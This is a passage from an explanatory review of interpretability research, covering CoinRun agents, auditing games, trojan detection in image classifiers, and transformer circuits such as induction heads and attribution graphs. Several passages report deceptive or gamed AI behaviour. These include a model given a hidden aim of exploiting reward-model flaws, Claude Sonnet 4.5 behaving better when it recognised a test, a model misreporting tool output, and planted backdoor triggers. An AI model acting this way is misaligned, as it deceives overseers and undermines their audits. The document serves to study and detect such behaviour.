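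The researchers then combined the layer's 32 neurons into a few directions and found the screen patches that activated each direction most strongly. They also coloured the screen to show where each direction raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its chances of success. Most directions detected recognizable things, such as coins, saws or enemies moving left.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the agent was in the air. The agent had no memory, so it no longer took the saw into account and landed on it. The researchers also found moments when the network detected something that wasn't there. Its value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin, and once fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's own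 body for a saw. The published failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such explanations would be right.

### Blinding the agent

To test their account properly, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that it could no longer use a chosen direction, v. They changed the weights w with which each neuron in the next layer reads from this one:

new w = w − ((w · v) / (v · v)) × v

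If w is (2, 1) and v is (1, 1), the new weights are (0.5, −0.5). An activation along v, such as (3, 3), now contributes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so it has no effect on the next layer. If the researchers had correctly identified the direction for saws, the edited agent should run into saws but otherwise play as before.

They tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that it failed for each reason:

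| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to miss saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The first edit made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and left everything else almost unchanged. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around. Few results from this period test an interpretation so directly, since the agent would have failed in different ways if either direction had been mislabeled.

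The edit only partly blinded the agent to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible to the original agent, it hit a saw in 32.2% of levels, so the edit had produced only about two fifths of the possible increase. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws, which the interface didn't show. An auditor who removes a dangerous feature therefore can't assume that the network has lost the corresponding ability.

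The interface also failed to reveal a larger problem, which was that the agent may not have been trying to collect coins. It showed that coins raised the agent's value estimate, as expected if the agent had learned to collect them. But in training the coin was always at the end of the level, and researchers who later moved it found that agents trained on CoinRun tend to run to the end and ignore the coin. Attribution on ordinary levels can't easily separate the two goals. Hilton and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this problem. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, a network can raise its value estimate by 1% for each of them, or by 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, and its predictions will be much the same. The dog and the tennis ball posed the same problem, but more is at stake when an AI system might learn the wrong goal.

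### Whether varied training makes features clearer

The third of the network's five convolutional layers was much easier to interpret than the others. It detected objects, and the game randomized how objects were arranged. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. A network that sees only a few game levels can memorize them, so it doesn't need a general coin detector.

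They trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers judged how many of the features in each agent made sense, without being told how many levels it had trained on. Averaged over agents and judges, the results were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
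| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements behind it are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how varied the training had been, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

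If the hypothesis is right, interpretability should become easier as people train systems on more varied tasks. It would also explain why Olah, in his 2020 slides, described Atari-playing agents as mostly lacking meaningful features, unlike ImageNet classifiers.

But feature visualization, which had worked well on InceptionV1, produced only clouds of colour beyond the agent's first layer. The researchers changed the jitter, the target and the game's artwork, but nothing helped. They think the agent recognizes objects from small arrangements of pixels, which works in a game with few visual patterns but gives unpredictable results on the strange images produced during optimization. They had to rely on screenshots from the game instead.

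### The auditing game

In all these studies, the researchers reported the faults they happened to find, and nobody knows how many they missed. The Clarity team's auditing game was meant to help researchers find problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a version in which one researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

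The flaw in the rifle example is hard to find because the network still classifies a dog alone or a cat alone correctly, so the auditor has to discover the combination. An auditor would naturally start by visualizing the "rifle" output, but the network was also trained on many images of real rifles, which may activate that output more strongly than any image of a dog with a cat.

In his review of the post, Filan wrote that it would be good to know how well the auditors had done. The team does not seem to have published any results, though even poor ones would have been useful. In his 2020 slides, Olah offers circuit edits and the handwritten curve detectors as evidence that the team was not fooling itself, but he doesn't mention the game. The omission is notable because the game was the team's own proposed measure of progress on its most important route to safety.

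### Planted faults in image classifiers

Researchers at other institutions ran similar tests. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained or collected 24 unusual versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and compared them with 12 normal copies. Four of the five methods they tested were forms of attribution. The fifth, called a caricature, is a feature visualization that exaggerates whatever a layer detects in a given photograph.

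No people took part. For each photograph, a program measured how different the pictures made from two models looked, and computed

score = (average distance from the suspect model's picture to the normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones)

The method detected a suspect model if its average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal model. Nearly all the methods detected models with an obviously unusual training, such as one on very noisy images. But those models mostly had lower accuracy as well, so anyone could have found them with an ordinary test. The other faults were much harder:

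| Planted fault | Models | Detected by caricatures | By integrated gradients | By Grad-CAM, another attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger that causes wrong answers | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Category numbers printed on some training images | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| One category missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The missing categories are a particularly bad failure because the model gets every image in them wrong, so checking accuracy one category at a time would find the fault immediately. An audit also has to find which inputs trigger a model's unusual behavior. Caricatures correctly flagged all six models, but in most layers they barely distinguished photographs that contained the hidden trigger from those that didn't.

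A person might notice things in the pictures that a measure of distance misses. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore tested people. They planted 12 faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50 by changing a small part of its training data. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong answer. There were three kinds:

- For four trojans, the trigger was a small picture pasted into the image, such as a smiling emoji that makes the network answer "bullfrog".
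- Another four responded to a visual style, such as an image redrawn in the texture of elephant skin.
- The rest responded to an ordinary object. If a photograph contained a fork, for instance, the network often answered "cicada".

The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The researchers used nine methods to generate pictures of what might trigger each wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

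No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best ones came from research on attacking networks. They optimize the output of an image generator to find a patch that fools the classifier in many photographs, or search for natural images with a similar effect. Feature visualization was among the worst methods when it used the Fourier representation from the 2017 recipe, but visualizing the output for the wrong answer was among the best when a small network drew the image.

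Visualizing neurons inside the network was less effective than visualizing its output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern of neurons, and that pictures of individual neurons contain too many distracting details. This weakens the case for a programme based on reading neurons one by one, at least when an auditor already knows which output is suspicious.

They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most had trouble outperforming a simple edge detector at locating it.

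The test was easier than a real audit in several ways. The pictures were made for the specific wrong answer that the trojan caused, which an auditor would first have to identify among 1,000 categories. Participants also chose the trigger from a list of possibilities. Networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so natural faults may be harder to detect. However, the participants were members of the public without access to the network, and a specialist with time to experiment might do much better.

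### The 2024 competition

A competition the following year gave specialists that chance. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, asked for new methods that would beat the previous best score of 49% on the 12 known trojans. Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network. The competition also revealed that the network contained four more trojans, all triggered by ordinary objects, and invited entrants to find them by any means. Their guesses were:

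| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Two of the five entries found all four triggers without a list of options. This is the best result for auditing image classifiers in these studies, and it is close to a win in the Clarity team's game. But the entrants already knew that the faults existed, what kind they were and which wrong answers they caused.

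Both successful methods compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, tests how sensitive a network's output is to concepts described in words, then lists those that affect the faulty network but not a normal ImageNet classifier. The Clarity team was working on this kind of comparison in 2019, under the name "model diffing", and Olah's slides mention unpublished work on it by Gabriel Goh. An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can use the same approach, but it won't reveal a fault that both versions share.

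Prototype Generation most closely resembles the 2017 technique. It optimizes pixels directly and uses a diversity term. It revealed three of the four triggers. Its creators, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, observed that maximizing an output tends to hide a trojan behind the stronger features of the real category, the same difficulty as with the rifles. They maximized cosine similarity instead, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

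Casper and colleagues' style trojans worked up to 100% of the time, but no method in either study, including the best available tools, reliably helped people identify them. A texture spread over a whole image may be too hard to describe, or people may not recognize it in a generated picture.

### The game with language models

Auditors of language models most want to find hidden aims, which may not correspond to any one wrong answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic planted such an aim in a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers gave their model documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited flaws that were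 described in the documents but not included in that training, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams that didn't know about the model's hidden aim had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find the aim.

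This is the published result Filan had asked for, on a much more relevant kind of system. It doesn't isolate the value of interpretability, because the teams with the weights also had the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A developer auditing its own model would also have its training data, but a hidden aim that arose by accident might not leave such clear evidence there.

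*AuditBench* (2026) made the auditing game repeatable. It uses 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent as the auditor. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. Evidence helps only if the auditor can interpret it, a problem Olah's group would have recognized from its own pictures.

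Some real audits before release now also use interpretability. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found that features for fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training. Suppressing these features made the model behave somewhat worse, which suggested that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on recognizing that it was being tested. In its 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran similar experiments and also traced why the model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned.

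In these cases, the researchers already had a suspicion and used the model's internals to investigate it. The most ambitious version of auditing would require inspecting everything the model had learned, which they did not do. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that superposition makes such a complete inspection difficult. As long as researchers can't untangle it, he said, a model may always have unknown behaviours that suddenly appear, and transformers seem to have much more superposition than the image classifiers on which his group developed its methods.

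## Circuits in language models: what had to change

The Clarity team studied InceptionV1 by first working out what its neurons represented and then reading the weights between them. At Anthropic, Olah and several colleagues tried the same approach on language models and had trouble with both steps. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that the approach had to be "significantly rethought". They started with the simplest transformers they could train, which had at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96.

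### How a transformer works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every position in a text. The list starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer contains a block of neurons, which works on one position at a time, and several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head at position i gives itself and every earlier position j a score:

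score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

Here x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are tables of weights. Softmax, which also turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, turns these scores into shares of the head's attention. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position i:

the sum over all j of share(i, j) × W_O W_V x_j

where W_O and W_V are two more tables of weights.

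Because of attention, researchers could no longer read weights as pictures. Each weight feeding a curve neuron in InceptionV1 always refers to the same relative position, such as two steps to the left, so a person can see a curve in the grids of weights. In a transformer, the text determines where an attention head takes information from, so there is no fixed grid to look at. Elhage and colleagues showed that convolution is the special case of attention in which each head always attends to the same relative position.

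"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) splits each attention head into two parts. W_Q and W_K determine which tokens the head attends to, and W_O and W_V determine what it copies from them. If a researcher records every head's attention pattern on a given text and holds those patterns fixed, the rest of an attention-only model becomes a weighted sum of its inputs.

The residual stream caused a different problem, because it has no neurons to visualize. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but no such function acts on the individual numbers in the residual stream. For example, if an early neuron writes (1, 2) to a stream of two numbers and a later neuron reads the stream with the weights (3, −1), the strength of their connection is 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. After the whole stream is rotated by 90 degrees, the early neuron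 writes (−2, 1) and the later one reads with (1, 3), so the connection is still 1. The model behaves exactly as before, although every number in the stream now means something different.

The product that the rotation leaves unchanged is called a virtual weight, and researchers can compute one for any two layers, however far apart. But many neurons share the stream. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

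Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about neurons in language models than about those in image classifiers, even though the two kinds are similar. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers suspected that superposition was the cause of the difficulty, and they left neurons out of their small models. This was a big omission, because the neuron blocks hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's weights.

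### Two heads that complete a repeated sequence

With only one layer of attention, a model can learn little more than patterns of three tokens, such as "keep", "in" and "mind", where the first can be some way back in the text. Elhage and colleagues could read these patterns directly from the weights, and they found an odd mistake. An attention head computes where to attend separately from what to copy, so if the same head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is a small success for interpretability, since the weights explain an error that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone.

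Two layers make a more powerful algorithm possible. Take the text "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", and treat each word and the full stop as one token. A head in the first layer looks one position back and adds a record of the previous token to each position. A head in the second layer then looks for positions where that record matches the current token. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the last "Aunt" produces this:

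| Token | Previous token, recorded by the first head | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | None | 0 | Under 1% |
| Sally | Aunt | 5 | 97% |
| waved | Sally | 0 | Under 1% |
| . | waved | 0 | Under 1% |
| Aunt | . | 0 | Under 1% |

The second head copies the word at the matching position, so "Sally" becomes the likely next word. Elhage and colleagues called it an induction head. In general, if A is followed by B earlier in a text, the head predicts B the next time A appears.

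To check this, the researchers gave the model random tokens repeated three times. The model could not have learned from its training text which random token follows which, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. As the explanation requires, the weights that determine where a head attends match a token with itself, and the weights that do the copying make the copied token more likely. This is probably the closest thing in a language model to the curve circuit, because it is an algorithm that people can read from the weights and that applies to any text. The explanation is incomplete even for the small model. The researchers later fixed a bug in their software and found that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

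### Learning from context

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, which complete repeated phrases, might be responsible for most of a language model's ability to learn from the text in its context. They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens improved abruptly, roughly between the first 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models' advantage in predicting the 500th token of a text over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an improvement of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as likely. Induction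 heads formed in the same period. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and they showed no abrupt improvement.

The changes in individual predictions also fit the explanation. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

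Two things appearing together could still have a common cause. For example, the models might have learned to combine their layers at that point, which could help with many things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. They did this by letting each head mix the key of a position, k_j = W_K x_j, with the key of the position before it:

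new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

where training chooses s, a number between 0 and 1. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In small models that had only attention, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability.

This is strong evidence for small models. For large ones the evidence is mostly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues say, and they did not remove heads from their largest models. The large models' weights were too complicated to analyze, so Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in them by testing heads on repeated random tokens. So less than three months after publishing the first success, researchers were relying more on behaviour and less on reading weights.

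### Attribution graphs

Further progress required a unit of analysis other than the neuron. Once sparse autoencoders could separate a layer's activations into features, Anthropic's researchers tried to connect those features into circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to a model's output on one prompt.

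To make them, the researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a calculation: it takes what goes into a block of neurons and predicts what comes out, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all the later ones:

a(l) = ReLU-like function of (W_enc(l) × x(l))

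ŷ(l) = the sum over all layers m up to l of W_dec(m→l) × a(m)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ(l) is the predicted output of that layer's neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

If features replace all the neurons, errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the version with features chose the same next token as the original about half the time. When studying a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference from the original output back at every layer as an unexplained error term. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's input is a plain sum.

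Suppose a feature for "Austin" gets input from a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, from a "name a capital" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and from an error term worth 0.2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 1.5 and 0.8. With the error term, the total is 2.5, so "Texas" provides 60% of the input. The complete graph for even a short prompt can have millions of such connections. A program removes the least important ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the explanation. People then group similar features by hand.

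The graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer differently from the original model. Researchers therefore finish by changing the features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

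### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Because the model produces one token at a time, it could write the second line without a plan and choose a rhyming word only at the end, which is what the researchers expected to find.

Instead, the graph led back from "rabbit" to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" were active there, and they activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The model had apparently chosen candidates for the end of the line before writing any of it. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons.

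The researchers then suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the final word when they did it at the line break but had no effect at other tokens. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. It usually rewrote the whole line to fit. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, activating "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

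This is good evidence that the model can plan, because the researchers predicted what their changes would do and where they would work. It is less clear how often the model plans, because they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

Attribution graphs can also contradict a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the total is around 92 and separately works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. It combines these results to get 95. When asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools. This is a concern for auditing, because anyone who relied on the model's explanation would have been wrong about its method.

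Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. On some prompts, the error terms hide nearly everything. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and spelling, the model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back through the prompt. An auditor would particularly want such a case explained.

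### The return of Aunt Sally

Holding attention fixed also limits what the graph can explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text about visiting Aunt Sally that ended with a second "Aunt". The model correctly continued with "Sally", and the graph attributed this to the earlier "Sally". But it didn't show why the model had attended to that word, which the work on induction heads had explained about three years earlier. Ameisen and colleagues admitted that this could be seen as a step backwards.

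Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap a few months later. An attention score multiplies something from one position by something from another. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

score = the sum over all i and j of a_i × b_j × (u_i · W v_j)

Features at the query position have activations a_i and directions u_i, features at the key position have activations b_j and directions v_j, and W combines W_Q and W_K. The full formula also has terms for constants and errors. The researchers can then list the pairs of features that contribute most to the attention score.

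On the Aunt Sally example, the method found a looser version of the 2021 circuit. Some heads still copy information about "Aunt" to the following "Sally", but because one token is a title and the other is a first name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues stopped these heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the model no longer repeated "Sally" and instead predicted typical names for aunts. They had to change about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensate when only a few stop working.

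So the idea of an induction head still applied in a commercial model, although the simple two-head diagram did not. Attention depends on how each position scores relative to the others, and the method can explain a high score for "Sally" without explaining why every other token scored lower. Researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

### One prompt instead of every input

The biggest change since 2020 is that an attribution graph explains only one output on one prompt. An account of the curve circuit's weights applies to every photograph because the weights never change between photographs, though the Clarity team could not account for all the small ones. A model might use different features to answer a different question about Texas, and the graph can't show that the model will never do a particular thing.

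Transcoders provide weights between features that apply to every prompt, so researchers could in principle read those instead. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found most of the weights hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. A large weight between two such features has no effect on what the model does.

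One remedy is to count a connection only to the extent that both features are active at once. For a weight V from feature i to feature j, with activations a_i and a_j, they computed

adjusted weight = V × (the average of a_i × a_j) / (the average of a_j)

The correction reduces a weight of 0.9 to 0 if the two features are never active together, but keeps a weight of 0.2 if they often are. The corrected weights made much more sense. However, the correction also removes connections through which one feature reliably keeps another inactive, since those features are never active together. InceptionV1's curve and dog-head circuits relied heavily on this kind of inhibition, so a method that hides it could miss the most interesting part of a circuit.

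Reading the general weights worked best for addition, where the researchers could test every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had mislabelled several of these addition features when they had only examples of text to go by. For example, they thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any total that ends in 5. They wondered how much worse their labels must be for dozens of slightly different refusal features.

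### Counting characters along a curve

One idea from the vision work reappeared unexpectedly in research on how a language model predicts line breaks. Many texts, such as old emails and printed source code, have lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict when a line will end, although its input is tokens and not an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

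They found families of features that each respond to a certain range of character counts. They compare them to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that are active when it is in a particular location. The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are similar, since each responds most to one orientation and less to its neighbours. A simplified family of three features might have these activations:

| Characters so far | Feature for about 20 | Feature for about 30 | Feature for about 40 |
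|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 34 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Three features are enough to represent any count from 20 to 40. For example, 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34.

Underneath the features, the model represents the count as a position along a curve in the space of its activations. Each stretch of the curve points in a somewhat different direction, so a single neuron can respond only to counts near 30, for example. If the counts lay along a straight line, a neuron could respond to all counts above 30 but not only to those near 30. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which helps the model compare the count with the width of the line of text and work out how much room is left.

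This complicates the idea that a network consists of separate features. If the model represents one continuous quantity, the number of features depends on how finely the transcoder divides it. The extra curve detectors that Gorton found between the known ones in InceptionV1 may have a similar explanation.

The finding only partly carries over to other models and tasks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same geometry in three open models and four tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. They found simple curves with place-like features where the model could get the quantity from individual tokens. Where it had to combine information from several positions or work out a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape. Qwen3-4B's curves were also twisted 4 to 10 times as strongly as those of the other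 models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Shared tools and sparser models

Anyone could inspect InceptionV1, but Claude's weights are private. Anthropic partly made up for this by releasing software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The website Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and reports replications and extensions of the work by researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

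Other researchers have continued to look for circuits automatically. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, noticed that existing methods treated a circuit as the same at every position in a text. That assumption is natural for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, but it fails even for a text as simple as "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt", where one head matters at "Sally" and the other at the final "Aunt".

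All of these methods try to simplify a tangled network after training, but the network can instead be trained to be less tangled. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the parts of each network that weren't needed for a particular task.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A person can follow this circuit from input to output through the model's actual weights, without a transcoder or an error term, as the Clarity team did with curves.

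At a given size, a model with sparser weights is worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the OpenAI group had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny for a language model. An auditor also has to examine the model that people use, which for now is a dense one. The group had some early success linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the sparse model's readable circuits could help explain the dense model's behaviour.

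## The dispute over whether this was useful alignment research

Researchers who moved from InceptionV1 to language models had to replace most of their methods, so people in AI safety disagree about whether the years spent on image classifiers were worthwhile. Some critics object to this research in particular, while others doubt that anyone can learn much about advanced AI from far weaker systems.

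### Whether findings survive as models grow

Jacob Steinhardt, co-author of the 2022 test of auditing methods on image classifiers, has made the general case for studying weaker systems. He accepts that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, so nobody can simply extend current trends. But he thinks that findings about how networks behave often survive such changes, and he gives three examples:

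- In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers. As far as Steinhardt knows, every kind of neural network since then has had the same weakness, and the main partial remedy, training on such examples, has also stayed the same.
- From about 2016, researchers found that networks already trained on other data needed fewer examples to learn a new task. With much more of this training, language models became able to learn a task from a handful of examples.
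- When a network meets unfamiliar inputs, Steinhardt expects it to extend what it has learned in a fairly sensible way. A network trained only on American photographs might ignore the words on a French street sign, or mistake it for a similar American one. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 10 for exactly what was intended, he gives networks about 8. He calls this a prediction, not evidence.

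The third example matters most for alignment. Training an AI on human approval might produce one that does what its trainers want or one that fools them, and the answers the two give during training may look the same. If networks have only a few natural ways to generalize, a little extra information could be enough to steer training towards the AI that does what its trainers want. Steinhardt thinks good interpretability tools could provide that information.

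Steinhardt also compares machine learning with biology. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists known as the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria, although many colleagues thought viruses too simple to teach them much. The group discovered restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied *E. coli* and worked out how genes regulate one another, and the essentials also hold in humans. One could object that living things share ancestors and neural networks don't. Steinhardt replies that the reason a finding generalizes often becomes obvious only afterwards.

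A commenter raised a better objection. The phage group already knew a lot about humans, so its members knew what to look for in bacteria. Aliens who had seen only *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. The commenter's point was that researchers who study today's networks to learn about future ones are like the aliens, because they haven't seen the networks they want to understand.

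Steinhardt's examples show that some findings last, but he picked them in hindsight. The image-classifier research has a mixed record. Superposition turned out to be even more important in language models, while pictures of neurons and grids of weights were much less useful there. This would have been hard to predict in 2020.

Another researcher argues that a safety method meant for powerful systems should also work on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, and calls this property "omniscaling". The main advantage of MNIST is speed, since one graphics processor can train 256 networks on it in 15 seconds. The researcher had used MNIST in three safety projects, including one on subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on meaningless-looking numbers from another model picked up that model's preference for a particular animal. The effect also appeared in a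 version of the experiment on MNIST, which suggested that it was not limited to language models.

This argument gives surprisingly little support to the work on InceptionV1. In 2022, the same researcher asked whether reverse engineering a whole network would work on MNIST. It seemed that it would not, because a small network might recognize digits accurately without containing any algorithm a person would find meaningful. The researcher assumed the same was true of language models and never pursued the idea.

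Olah's experience suggests that MNIST is too simple for this purpose. In a comment on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he listed visualizing very small networks among the dead ends of roughly his first three years in the field. The CoinRun experiments support this, since agents trained on only a few levels had few features that people could interpret. InceptionV1 may have been a better choice because it was small enough to study by hand but was trained on varied photographs.

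Evan Hubinger welcomed *Zoom In* in 2020 for a different reason. Its three claims, about features, circuits and universality, were specific enough for other researchers to test, so discovering a new circuit could count as a scientific result. His judgment has held up well, even though the claims have needed a lot of revision. Researchers could test universality, for example, by measuring how many neurons two networks share. One reader of *Zoom In* already suspected that networks whose layers add to a running total would work less like a set of readable steps, and that running total in transformers, called the residual stream, did cause trouble for the method.

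### Whether anyone could understand a powerful system

In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan wrote that the strongest argument against this kind of research was that people might not succeed at understanding a powerful system. He doubted that inspection by hand would scale. He was also unconvinced by Olah's forecast that concepts would become clearer, because a network can use concepts that people would understand and still store them in a form that people can't recover. Neuroscientists, for example, can't read a person's concepts from the wiring and chemistry of the brain, even though people easily understand one another's concepts.

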